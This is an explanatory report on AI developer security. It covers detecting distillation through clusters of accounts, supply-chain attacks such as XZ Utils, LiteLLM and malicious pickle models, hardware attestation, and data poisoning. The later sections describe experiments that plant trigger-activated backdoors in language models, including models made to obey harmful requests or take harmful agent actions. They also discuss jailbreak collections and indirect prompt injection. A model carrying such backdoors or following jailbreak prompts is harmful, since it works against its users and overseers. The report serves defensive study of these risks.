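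The prompts are also evidence. Ordinary customers ask about whatever they are working on, so their questions vary and often refer to earlier ones. Someone building a training set wants to cover a skill systematically, so they send many prompts with the same structure but different contents. Some prompts are useful mainly for training. For example, DeepSeek's accounts allegedly asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, and a developer can use such grades to reward a student model for good answers.

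Requests for reasoning can also indicate copying, because a student model learns more from the teacher model's reasoning than from its answers alone. In the DeepSeek case, prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A mathematics teacher might ask for the same thing, so these requests aren't sufficient evidence on their own.

### A cluster of unremarkable accounts

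Suppose a provider has a million honest accounts and a rival laboratory controls another 500. Each of the 500 sends 40 prompts a day, far below the provider's alarm threshold of 1,000. Together they collect 20,000 answers a day, or 600,000 in a month.

All of their prompts begin with a variation on an instruction that Anthropic gives as a typical example, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Suppose that 2% of honest customers use a similar instruction. An alarm based on the wording alone would flag 20,000 honest accounts along with the laboratory's 500, so only about 2.4% of the flagged accounts would belong to the laboratory.

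The provider then groups accounts by payment card and finds that the 500 accounts share ten cards, with 50 accounts on each. All 50 accounts on each card use the instruction. Among 50 unrelated honest accounts, one on average would use it, and the chance that ten or more would is about 1 in 20 million.

This does not yet prove distillation, because accounts on the same card are usually related. A bank, for example, might pay for 50 analysts with one card and give them all the same instruction. The investigator therefore has to compare the cluster's behaviour with a real team's. The bank's prompts would mostly arrive in office hours, concern its own data and include follow-up questions. If the 500 accounts together send about 14 prompts a minute, day and night, never follow up an answer and spread their questions evenly over hundreds of topics, a team like the bank's is no longer a good explanation.

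The method works less well when a proxy service mixes the laboratory's prompts with those of other customers. If only 4 of each account's 40 daily prompts come from the laboratory, each account's traffic will look varied and include real conversations. The provider can instead group prompts with a similar structure and check which accounts sent them.

Checking prompts for signs of distillation fails if the laboratory sends no prompts of its own. Some of the accused companies bought transcripts of resellers' customers' conversations, according to ClawBeat. Those customers had asked about whatever interested them, so the provider would see the usual signs of a reseller but no signs of distillation. Companies also fed their own users' conversations into Claude, which would make the prompts look like those of ordinary people.

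Neither Anthropic's February report nor Google's gives a false-positive rate for its detectors, so the number of accounts they catch is hard to interpret.

### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent customers used most. Stricter identity checks make false accounts more expensive, but Uren reports that grey-market dealers get past even live face checks through agents who travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete them in person. Stricter checks also require honest customers to hand over more personal data and wait longer for access. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described this trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

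Withholding the model's reasoning makes each answer less useful for training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that new methods reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) links the improvement to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning, and quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic called the evidence early. The company can count only the harvesting it detects, so a campaign that moved to undetected accounts would also look like a reduction. The restriction also makes work harder for programmers who read the reasoning to find out why an answer went wrong, and for researchers who study it for signs of unsafe behaviour.

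A provider can also give suspected distillers worse answers. Google uses real-time defences that can lower a student model's performance. The American agencies recommend reducing the depth of reasoning or varying the style of answers for suspect accounts without telling the customer, because a warning would prompt a real distiller to change accounts. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million honest accounts, 1,000 customers would get worse answers and not know to appeal. Outside safety testers are especially likely to be flagged because they too send thousands of systematic prompts, and testing a weakened model could lead them to underestimate what the real one can do. The agencies want providers to tell these testers about any changes, which requires providers to identify the testers first.

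### Marking the answers

A developer can also try to show afterwards that a rival trained on its model's answers. One way is to watermark the answers with a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words. At each step, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into favoured and other tokens, and makes the favoured ones slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can count how many favoured tokens a text contains.

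A student model trained on watermarked answers may pick up the watermark's preference for certain tokens. Suppose half of all tokens are favoured and the student chooses them 51% of the time. In 10,000 tokens of its output, the developer would expect 5,100 favoured tokens instead of 5,000, and an unrelated model would produce an excess that large about 2% of the time. In 100,000 tokens, the expected excess is 1,000. If the tokens are independent, the chance that an unrelated model would produce that excess is less than one in a billion.

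Experiments confirm that watermarks can survive training. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) detected the watermark in a student model even when only 5% of its training text had carried it, a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The test required access to the student's weights, but several of the accused companies publish theirs, so it could be practical in some real cases.

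The marks are much less reliable against someone who expects them. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that student models lost the mark after further training on ordinary text. Students also needed far more examples to learn the marks that distort the text least, which honest users would prefer. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student's makers could deliberately remove an inherited mark while preserving the student's skills. All of these experiments used models far smaller than commercial frontier models.

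Watermarks are also least effective in some of the areas distillers most want to copy, such as computer code and mathematics. Often only one next token is correct there, which leaves little room for a pattern. A watermark that survives shows only that the student learned from the teacher's answers. The student's developers may have collected those answers from public websites, where people often post them.

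### What the accusations establish

China has replied that the charge is unfounded and hypocritical. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson responded to American threats of sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model by saying that the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also argued that Kimi K3 and similar models had appeared too soon after their American rivals for copying to explain them. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

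The point about American companies has some support. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the American investment firm Sequoia Capital, notes that Western laboratories use Chinese models as teachers. But those models are openly available, so nobody needs false accounts to use them. The argument about release dates is weaker, because a campaign that can switch to a new teacher within a day could start collecting answers almost at once.

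How much the distillers gained is much harder to establish. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the teacher's answers, and only the accused companies could do that. The volume of exchanges is a poor substitute for that test, because a small set of good examples can matter a great deal in post-training, which is why the Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 worth using. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they came to 150 million tokens, about 0.001% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it trained V3. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

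Better defences may provide a partial test of whether a developer depends on distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, and that one person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This suggests that Z.AI depended on American models to some extent. However, the account comes from a single anonymous source, and Z.AI still released another model that month, built on one it already had.

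The American developers have a commercial interest in making this accusation, since Chinese companies offer competing models at lower prices. Anthropic also used the findings in its February report to argue for chip export controls, which it had long supported. These interests don't make the findings false, but the company making the accusation also holds the evidence, and independent access to some of the records would help others check it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has pointed out the irony that Anthropic itself trained on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission.

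Nobody has publicly shown that the Chinese state directed these campaigns. The September advisory described the companies as acting "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that this is an inference, with no direct evidence of direction or coordination. Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). This is direct use by a state institution, but it does not show that anyone in government ordered DeepSeek, Alibaba or the others to collect the millions of answers described in the advisory.

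## Checking software, models and hardware from suppliers

AI developers have to watch their suppliers as well as their customers, because they rely on outside software projects, data sellers, cloud companies and chip makers. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with something the developer gets from one of these suppliers. The attacker doesn't need to break into the developer's network, because the developer brings the tampered item inside.

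### What a developer takes from others

| Supply | Possible tampering | Where a trace may appear |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source packages | Extra code in a new release | Differences from the public source code, unexpected network connections |
| Pretrained models | Code that runs when somebody loads the file, or a backdoor in the weights | Commands inside the file, or the model's behaviour |
| Datasets | Poisoned examples | Changed files or sources |
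| Cloud services | Misuse of an administrator's account at the provider | The provider's access logs |
| Contractors | Shared or stolen log-ins | Use from unfamiliar devices or for unrelated work |
| Chips and firmware (the software built into a device) | Added components or altered firmware | Physical inspection, signed reports from the chip |

Many of these suppliers depend on others. A research program might use 50 open-source packages directly, and those may install hundreds more that nobody at the developer has examined.

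Software updates are good cover for malicious code because security teams tell everyone to install them quickly. An update comes from an address the firewall already allows, often installs automatically, and runs with the same permissions as the old version. It can also reach thousands of victims at once. In 2020 intruders put a backdoor into updates for Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds. The updates carried the company's valid digital signature, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor about nine months after the first tampered update, while investigating a breach of its own network. The American government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which denied involvement.

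### XZ Utils and the half-second delay

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most versions of Linux include. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote log-ins were using a lot of processor time on a development version of Debian Linux. A failed log-in that normally took 0.299 seconds now took 0.807. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and found a backdoor, which he described in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). The backdoor let anyone with a secret key run commands on an affected machine without logging in.

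Freund did not consider himself a security researcher, and he first assumed that somebody had tampered with Debian's copy. The delay disappeared when he started the log-in program by hand, because the backdoor was fully active only under normal operating conditions. An analyst who tested the program only that way might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

The person responsible used the name Jia Tan and had spent more than two years earning the project's trust. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how. Jia Tan sent a harmless first contribution in October 2021. In spring 2022, strangers began complaining on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urging its maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly,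 and in March 2023 published a first release.

The backdoor came out with version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024. Freund privately warned Debian and other Linux distributors on 28 March, 33 days later. The affected versions had reached development and test editions of several Linux systems but few machines in everyday use.

Others had seen warning signs earlier. On 4 March, testers of Red Hat's versions of Linux began seeing memory errors in the function where the backdoor started. Jia Tan published a supposed fix within days. Users normally report such errors to a project's maintainers, but one of this project's maintainers had planted the backdoor. Many of the email addresses used to pressure Collin appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked databases. That is weak evidence on its own, since people who value privacy also use new addresses, but it could have justified a closer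 look before Collin handed over control.

Many people suspected a state because of the patience and skill involved, but this remains unproved. Security researcher Dave Aitel thought the operation fitted the pattern of APT29, a group believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Intercept (2024) quoted Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who called the care taken abnormally sophisticated but saw no indication yet of whether a state was behind it.

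A withdrawn release can stay in circulation for years. In August 2025 the security company Binarly found the backdoor in at least 35 ready-made Linux images on a public download site. Debian's developers left their images on the site as historical copies that nobody should use on a real system.

### Compromises of AI software

An early case involved PyTorch, a software library that many AI developers use to train models. Its nightly test version depended on a package called torchtriton, which the team kept on its own download site. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software, and the standard installer gave PyPI's copy priority. PyTorch's account covers installations on Linux between 25 December 2022 and 30 December, when the team learned of the package. The malicious code collected log-in keys and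 up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them out disguised as requests to look up internet addresses. The security company Wiz (2022) reported that the package's creator denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data.

Many models on model-sharing sites circulate as pickle files, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. Python runs those instructions while loading the file, so opening a model can give an attacker control of the machine. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* reported that they had evaded detection. The files were damaged, but the malicious instructions could still run, and the makers of the scanning tool Picklescan later updated it to examine such files. Hugging Face removed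 the models within 24 hours of the disclosure, according to CNCF's *nullifAI*.

A fake version of Alibaba's Qwen2 appeared on Hugging Face on 27 March 2026, and a researcher reported it three days later, according to Ali's *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*. In May, Ali found another malicious upload through automated scanning. Hugging Face had already flagged it as unsafe, but anyone could still download it (Ali, *Malicious ML Model Report*, 2026). Such a warning only protects users who read it, and an automated download may never display it.

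The attack on LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use models from many providers, was more serious because the package often runs on machines that hold keys to several AI services. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. These versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and log-in keys and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) describes how an engineer discovered the malware by accident. A plugin in the engineer's code editor had installed the package automatically, and a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. The engineer looked for the cause with help from Claude Code. FutureSearch found no matching release in LiteLLM's public code repository and reported the package. Hundreds of automated accounts then flooded the public discussion, and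 somebody closed the report from the project owner's account. A maintainer who dismisses a well-documented warning without explanation may have lost control of the account.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. Attackers had compromised Trivy earlier, and LiteLLM believes they used stolen credentials to reach its publishing system. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, also publicly linked the attack to Trivy on the day it happened.

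LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. The security company Integrity360 dates FutureSearch's discovery to 11:48 and PyPI's quarantine to 13:38, about three hours after the first upload. The 40-minute figure is hard to reconcile with this timeline, because it would put the quarantine before the discovery. LiteLLM advised everyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check their systems.

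| Case | Malicious version available | Discovery | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | 24 February 2024 | 28 March 2024 | 33 days | Slow log-ins |
| PyTorch nightly | By 25 December 2022 | 30 December 2022 | About 5 days | Team learned of a package with a duplicate name |
| Fake Qwen2 model | 27 March 2026 | 30 March 2026 | 3 days | A researcher found it |
| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026, 10:39 | The same day, 11:48 | 69 minutes | A crash |

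The XZ and LiteLLM attackers made mistakes that users noticed. Better-written malware could have lasted much longer.

### Checks on software and model files

The first step is an inventory of every component the developer uses, including those that other components install, with the version, the source and the machines each one runs on. The developer can then find out quickly whether a newly discovered compromise affects its systems, though an inventory does not show that any component is safe. Short-lived build machines are easy to miss because they install software, do one job and are deleted. LiteLLM published scripts that search the logs of such machines for the two malicious versions of its package.

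Pinning means installing only a specified version of each component. A stricter form also records the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer approved earlier. LiteLLM's official server image was unaffected by the attack because it used pinned components. But pinning would also have kept a backdoored copy of XZ in place if somebody had already approved it.

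Developers can also wait before approving anything new. A seven-day delay would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM, PyTorch and Qwen2 files, though not XZ. It would postpone urgent security fixes, so a developer needs a faster route for those. And if everyone waited without examining new releases, nobody would find the malware during the delay.

To sign a file digitally, the publisher uses a private key to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not that the file is harmless. Anthony Liguori (2024), replying to Freund's message, pointed out that the XZ attacker evidently had the signing key and could have altered older releases too. Signatures are more useful against an outsider who has stolen only a publishing password. LiteLLM now signs its server images,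 but an attacker who controls the build system may also be able to use the signing key.

A reproducible build tests whether a finished program matches its public source code. Two parties compile the same code separately, using the same tools and settings, and compare the results bit by bit. If the results are identical, neither party added anything while building the program. In the XZ case, the script that activated the backdoor was only in the packaged release, so a build made directly from the public code store would not have activated it. Comparing the files in the release with those in the code store would also have revealed the script, but it might not have raised suspicion, because packaging normally adds many legitimate files and this script was an altered copy of a common one. The rest of the backdoor was in the code store, disguised as test data. If the script had been there too,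 both parties' builds would have contained the backdoor and still matched.

After its own incident, LiteLLM compared earlier packages with their source code and found no further tampering. An outside firm reviewed the last 20 versions, according to LiteLLM's account of a public meeting.

A provenance record is a tamper-evident history of a file, and it is trustworthy only if the system that writes it is secure. For software, the build system signs a statement of which source code, tools and settings produced a file with a particular hash. The LiteLLM packages bypassed the official build system, so they would have lacked this statement, and an installer that required it could have refused them.

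Provenance matters even more for model weights, because a developer usually can't rebuild a model to check it. Training costs too much, and because of small rounding differences, a second run may not produce identical weights. For each saved copy, or checkpoint, the developer can record the hash of the previous checkpoint, the training code, the settings, a list of data files and the person who started the job. Each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry. The developer has to store the newest hash where the people running the training can't change it, or an intruder with their access could rewrite the whole chain. Even if the chain is complete and shows how the model was made, the training data could still have been poisoned.

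In isolated testing, the developer runs a component on a machine without real credentials or a route to the internal network, and records which files it reads and which addresses it contacts. Honeytokens are useful here because a compression tool, for example, has no reason to read a cloud password. Ali examined one of the malicious models in a controlled environment and saw it run commands, read sensitive files and contact outside machines. Such a test shows only what the component did under those conditions. The XZ backdoor responded only to a particular key, so a test would probably have revealed only the delay. Developers can remove the pickle problem by using a format such as safetensors, which stores numbers and descriptions but no program code, though a backdoor in the weights would survive the conversion.

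An automatic scanner's usefulness depends on the base rate, meaning the share of the items it checks that are malicious. In February 2026 the security firm Koi.ai found 824 malicious or unauthorised add-ons among about 10,700 on ClawHub, a marketplace for AI agents, according to the American think tank FDD (2026). A scanner that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 742 true alarms and 99 false ones, so 88% of its alarms would be correct. Suppose instead that a developer receives 24,000 updates a year from established projects and that one is malicious. The same scanner would raise about 240 false alarms and at most one true one.

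Signed checkpoints protect a model after it has passed its tests, when an intruder might replace the approved weights with an altered copy before the developer deploys them. The developer signs the hash of the approved checkpoint, and each server verifies the signature before loading the file. For a 1 TB model, the developer can divide the file into 1,000 pieces, hash them in parallel and sign the list of hashes. The list also makes it possible to identify which piece has changed. The servers also need an up-to-date list of permitted versions, because an older checkpoint with a known weakness would still have a valid signature. Signature checks do not detect tampering during training or changes to the weights in a server's memory after loading.

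### Contractors and the Mythos Preview access

File checks don't help when an outsider uses a supplier's legitimate account. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. SiliconANGLE says the group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group had access from the day Anthropic announced the model, which The Next Web gives as 7 April, and supported its claims with screenshots and a live demonstration.

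Fortune (2026) also reported that the group had gained access partly through a contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating reported access through a supplier's environment and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The source told Bloomberg that the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. None of these reports links the group to a state, but an intelligence service could also gain access through a contractor, by recruiting or impersonating one.

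This is probably the two-week breach described earlier, which the commentary on Anthropic's August risk report attributes to a flaw in a data collection platform. The press reports emphasize the contractor's credentials instead, but both explanations could be true if the contractor's account gave the group access to the platform.

Two weeks of regular use leaves plenty of records. A developer could compare each contractor's queries with the work the developer ordered, and look for accounts that several people use from different places. Both checks are much easier if every contractor employee has a separate account that works only on an approved device and expires when the task ends. If a contractor's employees all share one key, an outsider's queries are mixed with theirs. Model testers' queries are better compared with their assigned tasks than with the behaviour of ordinary customers.

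### What a test can show about hardware

An attacker can alter hardware at the factory, during delivery or in the data centre. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described NSA staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing surveillance devices and resealing the boxes. The NSA declined to discuss specific operations. Buyers can use tamper-evident seals, compare a delivered circuit board with photographs of a trusted one and inspect more closely any goods that arrive late or by an unexpected route.

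*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also calls for X-raying, materials analysis and electrical testing of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. These methods can reveal an extra component on a board or a counterfeit part, but they are far less suited to finding a small change inside a chip. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips have more than 200 billion transistors, and inspecting the lower layers in detail usually means destroying the chip. The inspector also needs a trustworthy design to compare the chip with.

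Firmware is easier to check remotely, through a procedure called attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip. As the chip starts up, it records a hash of each piece of firmware before running it, and then signs the list. Another machine verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved firmware. A match shows that a chip with a genuine key started with the expected firmware. Attestation cannot reveal malicious firmware that the manufacturer approved under pressure from a government, or a chip built to report false hashes.

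Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the main computer cannot read the chip's protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. If 100 of 10,000 chips are faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If an attacker altered only five, the chance of including one falls to about 14%.

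Even when a tester has the altered chip, a functional test may miss the alteration. Suppose a hidden circuit responds only to one particular 128-bit input. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a tester trying a billion a second would need roughly 10²² years to try them all. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a backdoor added during manufacture could bypass every other protection. A buyer can limit the damage by keeping the chip off any network through which it could receive commands or send data.

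### China's questions about Nvidia's chips

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called serious security problems in the H20, an AI chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. The quoted passage names no experts and gives no technical details.

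Nvidia denied it in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its chips contained none of the three and that such features would be a gift to hackers. It pointed to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* adds that Nvidia published the denial in English and Chinese and urged American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling features in chips. Those proposals gave China a reason to ask, but they concerned future chips and are not evidence that the H20 has such features.

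Both governments also had interests in the dispute, since the United States was restricting sales of AI chips to China and China wanted its companies to buy domestic ones. A customer could test part of the claim by recording all traffic from a machine with H20 chips. Unexplained messages containing the machine's location would support the accusation. Finding none would be weaker evidence for Nvidia, because a hidden function might be waiting for a command. Letting independent experts examine the chip's design and firmware would help more than further statements from either side.

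### Why the SL5 standard starts with buildings, chips and staff

The SL5 Task Force published a preliminary draft of its standard in March 2026. The draft sets out 43 security controls to supplement a catalogue from NIST, the American standards agency. The draft is meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and to let developers switch to it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

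The draft would put the development, training and internal use of the most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would be kept in "weight enclaves" inside that network, where only tested and signed code could run and hardware would limit outgoing data. Connections between sites would need two encryption devices in series, each from a different manufacturer, so that a flaw or backdoor in one would not expose the traffic. This protection weakens if both devices contain the same faulty component.

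The draft requires the developer to keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by importance, assess them continuously, and use contracts that pass the security requirements on to subcontractors. All outside data would first go into a physically separate staging area, where software would screen it and people would review all or a sample of the flagged files. The developer would record which version of the detector screened each item so that it could rescan older data when the detector improved. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no current detector is good enough against sophisticated attackers.

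The draft begins with facilities, hardware and workforce because these take years to prepare. A developer can start pinning its software versions within weeks, but it cannot quickly add shielding to a finished data centre or recruit and vet a large trusted staff. Chip makers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory. According to the draft, even Nvidia's Blackwell chips are not secure enough, because their memory protection depends partly on the main processor and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

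Money alone may not close some of the gaps. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. The draft allows a company's own security chief to certify a secure facility, and they leave open how much assurance such a facility provides.

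## Detecting poisoned training data

In data poisoning, somebody plants text in a dataset to change how a model trained on it will behave. A poisoned dataset can still come from the expected supplier and match its recorded hash. The planted text may look like any other web page, code file or rated answer, and a training set contains far more of these than anyone can read.

### Where the data comes from and who can alter it

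| Data | Main use | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and code | Pre-training (the main training run) | Anyone who can post on a site, edit a page or take over an abandoned one |
| Purchased datasets | Both stages | The seller, its staff and suppliers, or an intruder in its systems |
| Human ratings and sample answers | Post-training | Raters, the firms that employ them, staff who manage the data |
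| User feedback | Post-training | Any customer, especially one who controls many accounts |
| Text written by other models | Both stages | Staff who choose the model and its instructions, or anyone who has tampered with that model |

Outsiders can poison web text cheaply, but they cannot be sure of the result. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because the attacker does not control whether the text survives filtering, ends up in a training run or has the intended effect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on web pages. They simulated the comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, without touching any live site. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the quality filters kept 5.5% of those, which gives

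0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

Roughly one page in 750 could carry a planted comment into the training data. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the dataset whose filters the researchers used. Planted advertisements did not get in, because the archive stores pages without the text of their adverts. Commercial developers may filter differently, so the one-in-750 figure is only a guide.

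Some planted material has already reached public datasets. People who object to AI companies collecting their work run tools that feed meaningless or subtly wrong pages to web crawlers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 different documents from three sites running such tools in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026. They also searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset built from earlier archives. Those archives had captured 36 pages from one of the tools, and the search found one of them in FineWeb.

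An insider can target poisoned data much more precisely than an outsider. Someone who works on post-training can read the filters, see which examples the developer will use, and add poisoned examples to a dataset small enough for each one to matter. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably check this data less strictly than web text, because they expect attacks from the internet more than from their own staff. But an insider has to use an account to change a dataset, which leaves a record if the developer logs those changes.

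### How few documents are enough

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

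The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the number of tokens set by this rule. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three times.

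The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of the text it produced. A rise of more than 50 indicated noticeably garbled text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The amount of clean training text made almost no difference to these results, although the largest model had seen over 20 times as much as the smallest.

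The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned existing models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

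Souly and colleagues did not test models larger than 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are much larger. They also put the poison straight into the training data, so the results do not show whether filters would have removed it. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive post-training, or whether 250 documents could teach something more complex, such as taking a harmful action in a particular setting. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

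Later work partly answers this for small models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that poison from pre-training could survive clean post-training and make an AI agent take a harmful action. The effect grew with model size up to 4 billion parameters, the largest size tested. It was much weaker at low doses, though even the lowest dose was ten times the 250 documents used in the earlier study. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another and found the opposite trend, as fine-tuning removed more of the preference from larger models. A developer therefore cannot rely on post-training to remove the effects of poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a research note, describes the key open question as whether more sophisticated behaviours need more poison.

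### Why reading a random sample fails

The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, their share of the training data was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%,

or about one token in 620,000.

Suppose that documents average 1,000 tokens, so the training set contains about 260 million of them, and that 250 are poisoned. If reviewers read 10,000 documents chosen at random, the chance that any of them is poisoned is about 1%. To raise the chance to 95%, they would have to read about 3.1 million. At a minute each, that would take one person 26 years of full-time work, and the reader would still have to recognise the poisoned document. If the training set had 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek V3's did, a sample of 10,000 would include one of the 250 about once in 6,000 attempts, though nobody has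 shown that so few could poison a model of that kind.

An automatic filter can check every document, and its false alarms do less harm than those of a system that looks for spies among staff. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of the 260 million documents, the developer can leave those 2.6 million harmless documents out. If the filter also catches 90% of the 250 poisoned documents, 25 remain, well below the 100 that failed in the experiment. But if somebody had planted 2,500, the same filter would leave 250, so a developer cannot tell from the catch rate alone whether it is safe.

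Detecting whether anyone has attacked the dataset is much harder than removing most of the poison. The filter would flag 225 poisoned documents along with 2.6 million harmless ones, or about one poisoned document in 11,600. Investigators need another clue, such as a shared source, to pick out the 225.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

The best-known claim that somebody poisoned a commercial model through public data concerns DeepSeek's R1. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher, had published a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules) on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt mentioned Pliny's work, even without internet access. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained the model on the GitHub collection.

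That is possible, since developers collect a lot of public code and text. But Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator show no training data and quote no statement from DeepSeek. The confirmation they cite is Figueroa's own tweet about the same result.

R1 may instead have recognised Pliny's name from ordinary online discussion and guessed what the user wanted, or it may just have been easy to jailbreak. *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) describes tests in which every attempt against DeepSeek worked, so one more success is weak evidence of poisoning.

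In a similar case, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max produced obscene lyrics after a prompt led it to text that Pliny had placed online. Some observers called this poisoned training data. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, told The Stack that he would classify it as indirect prompt injection, because the model had found the text with its search tool while answering. That explanation does not fit R1 if it was really offline, but the case shows how easily people confuse prompt injection with poisoned training data.

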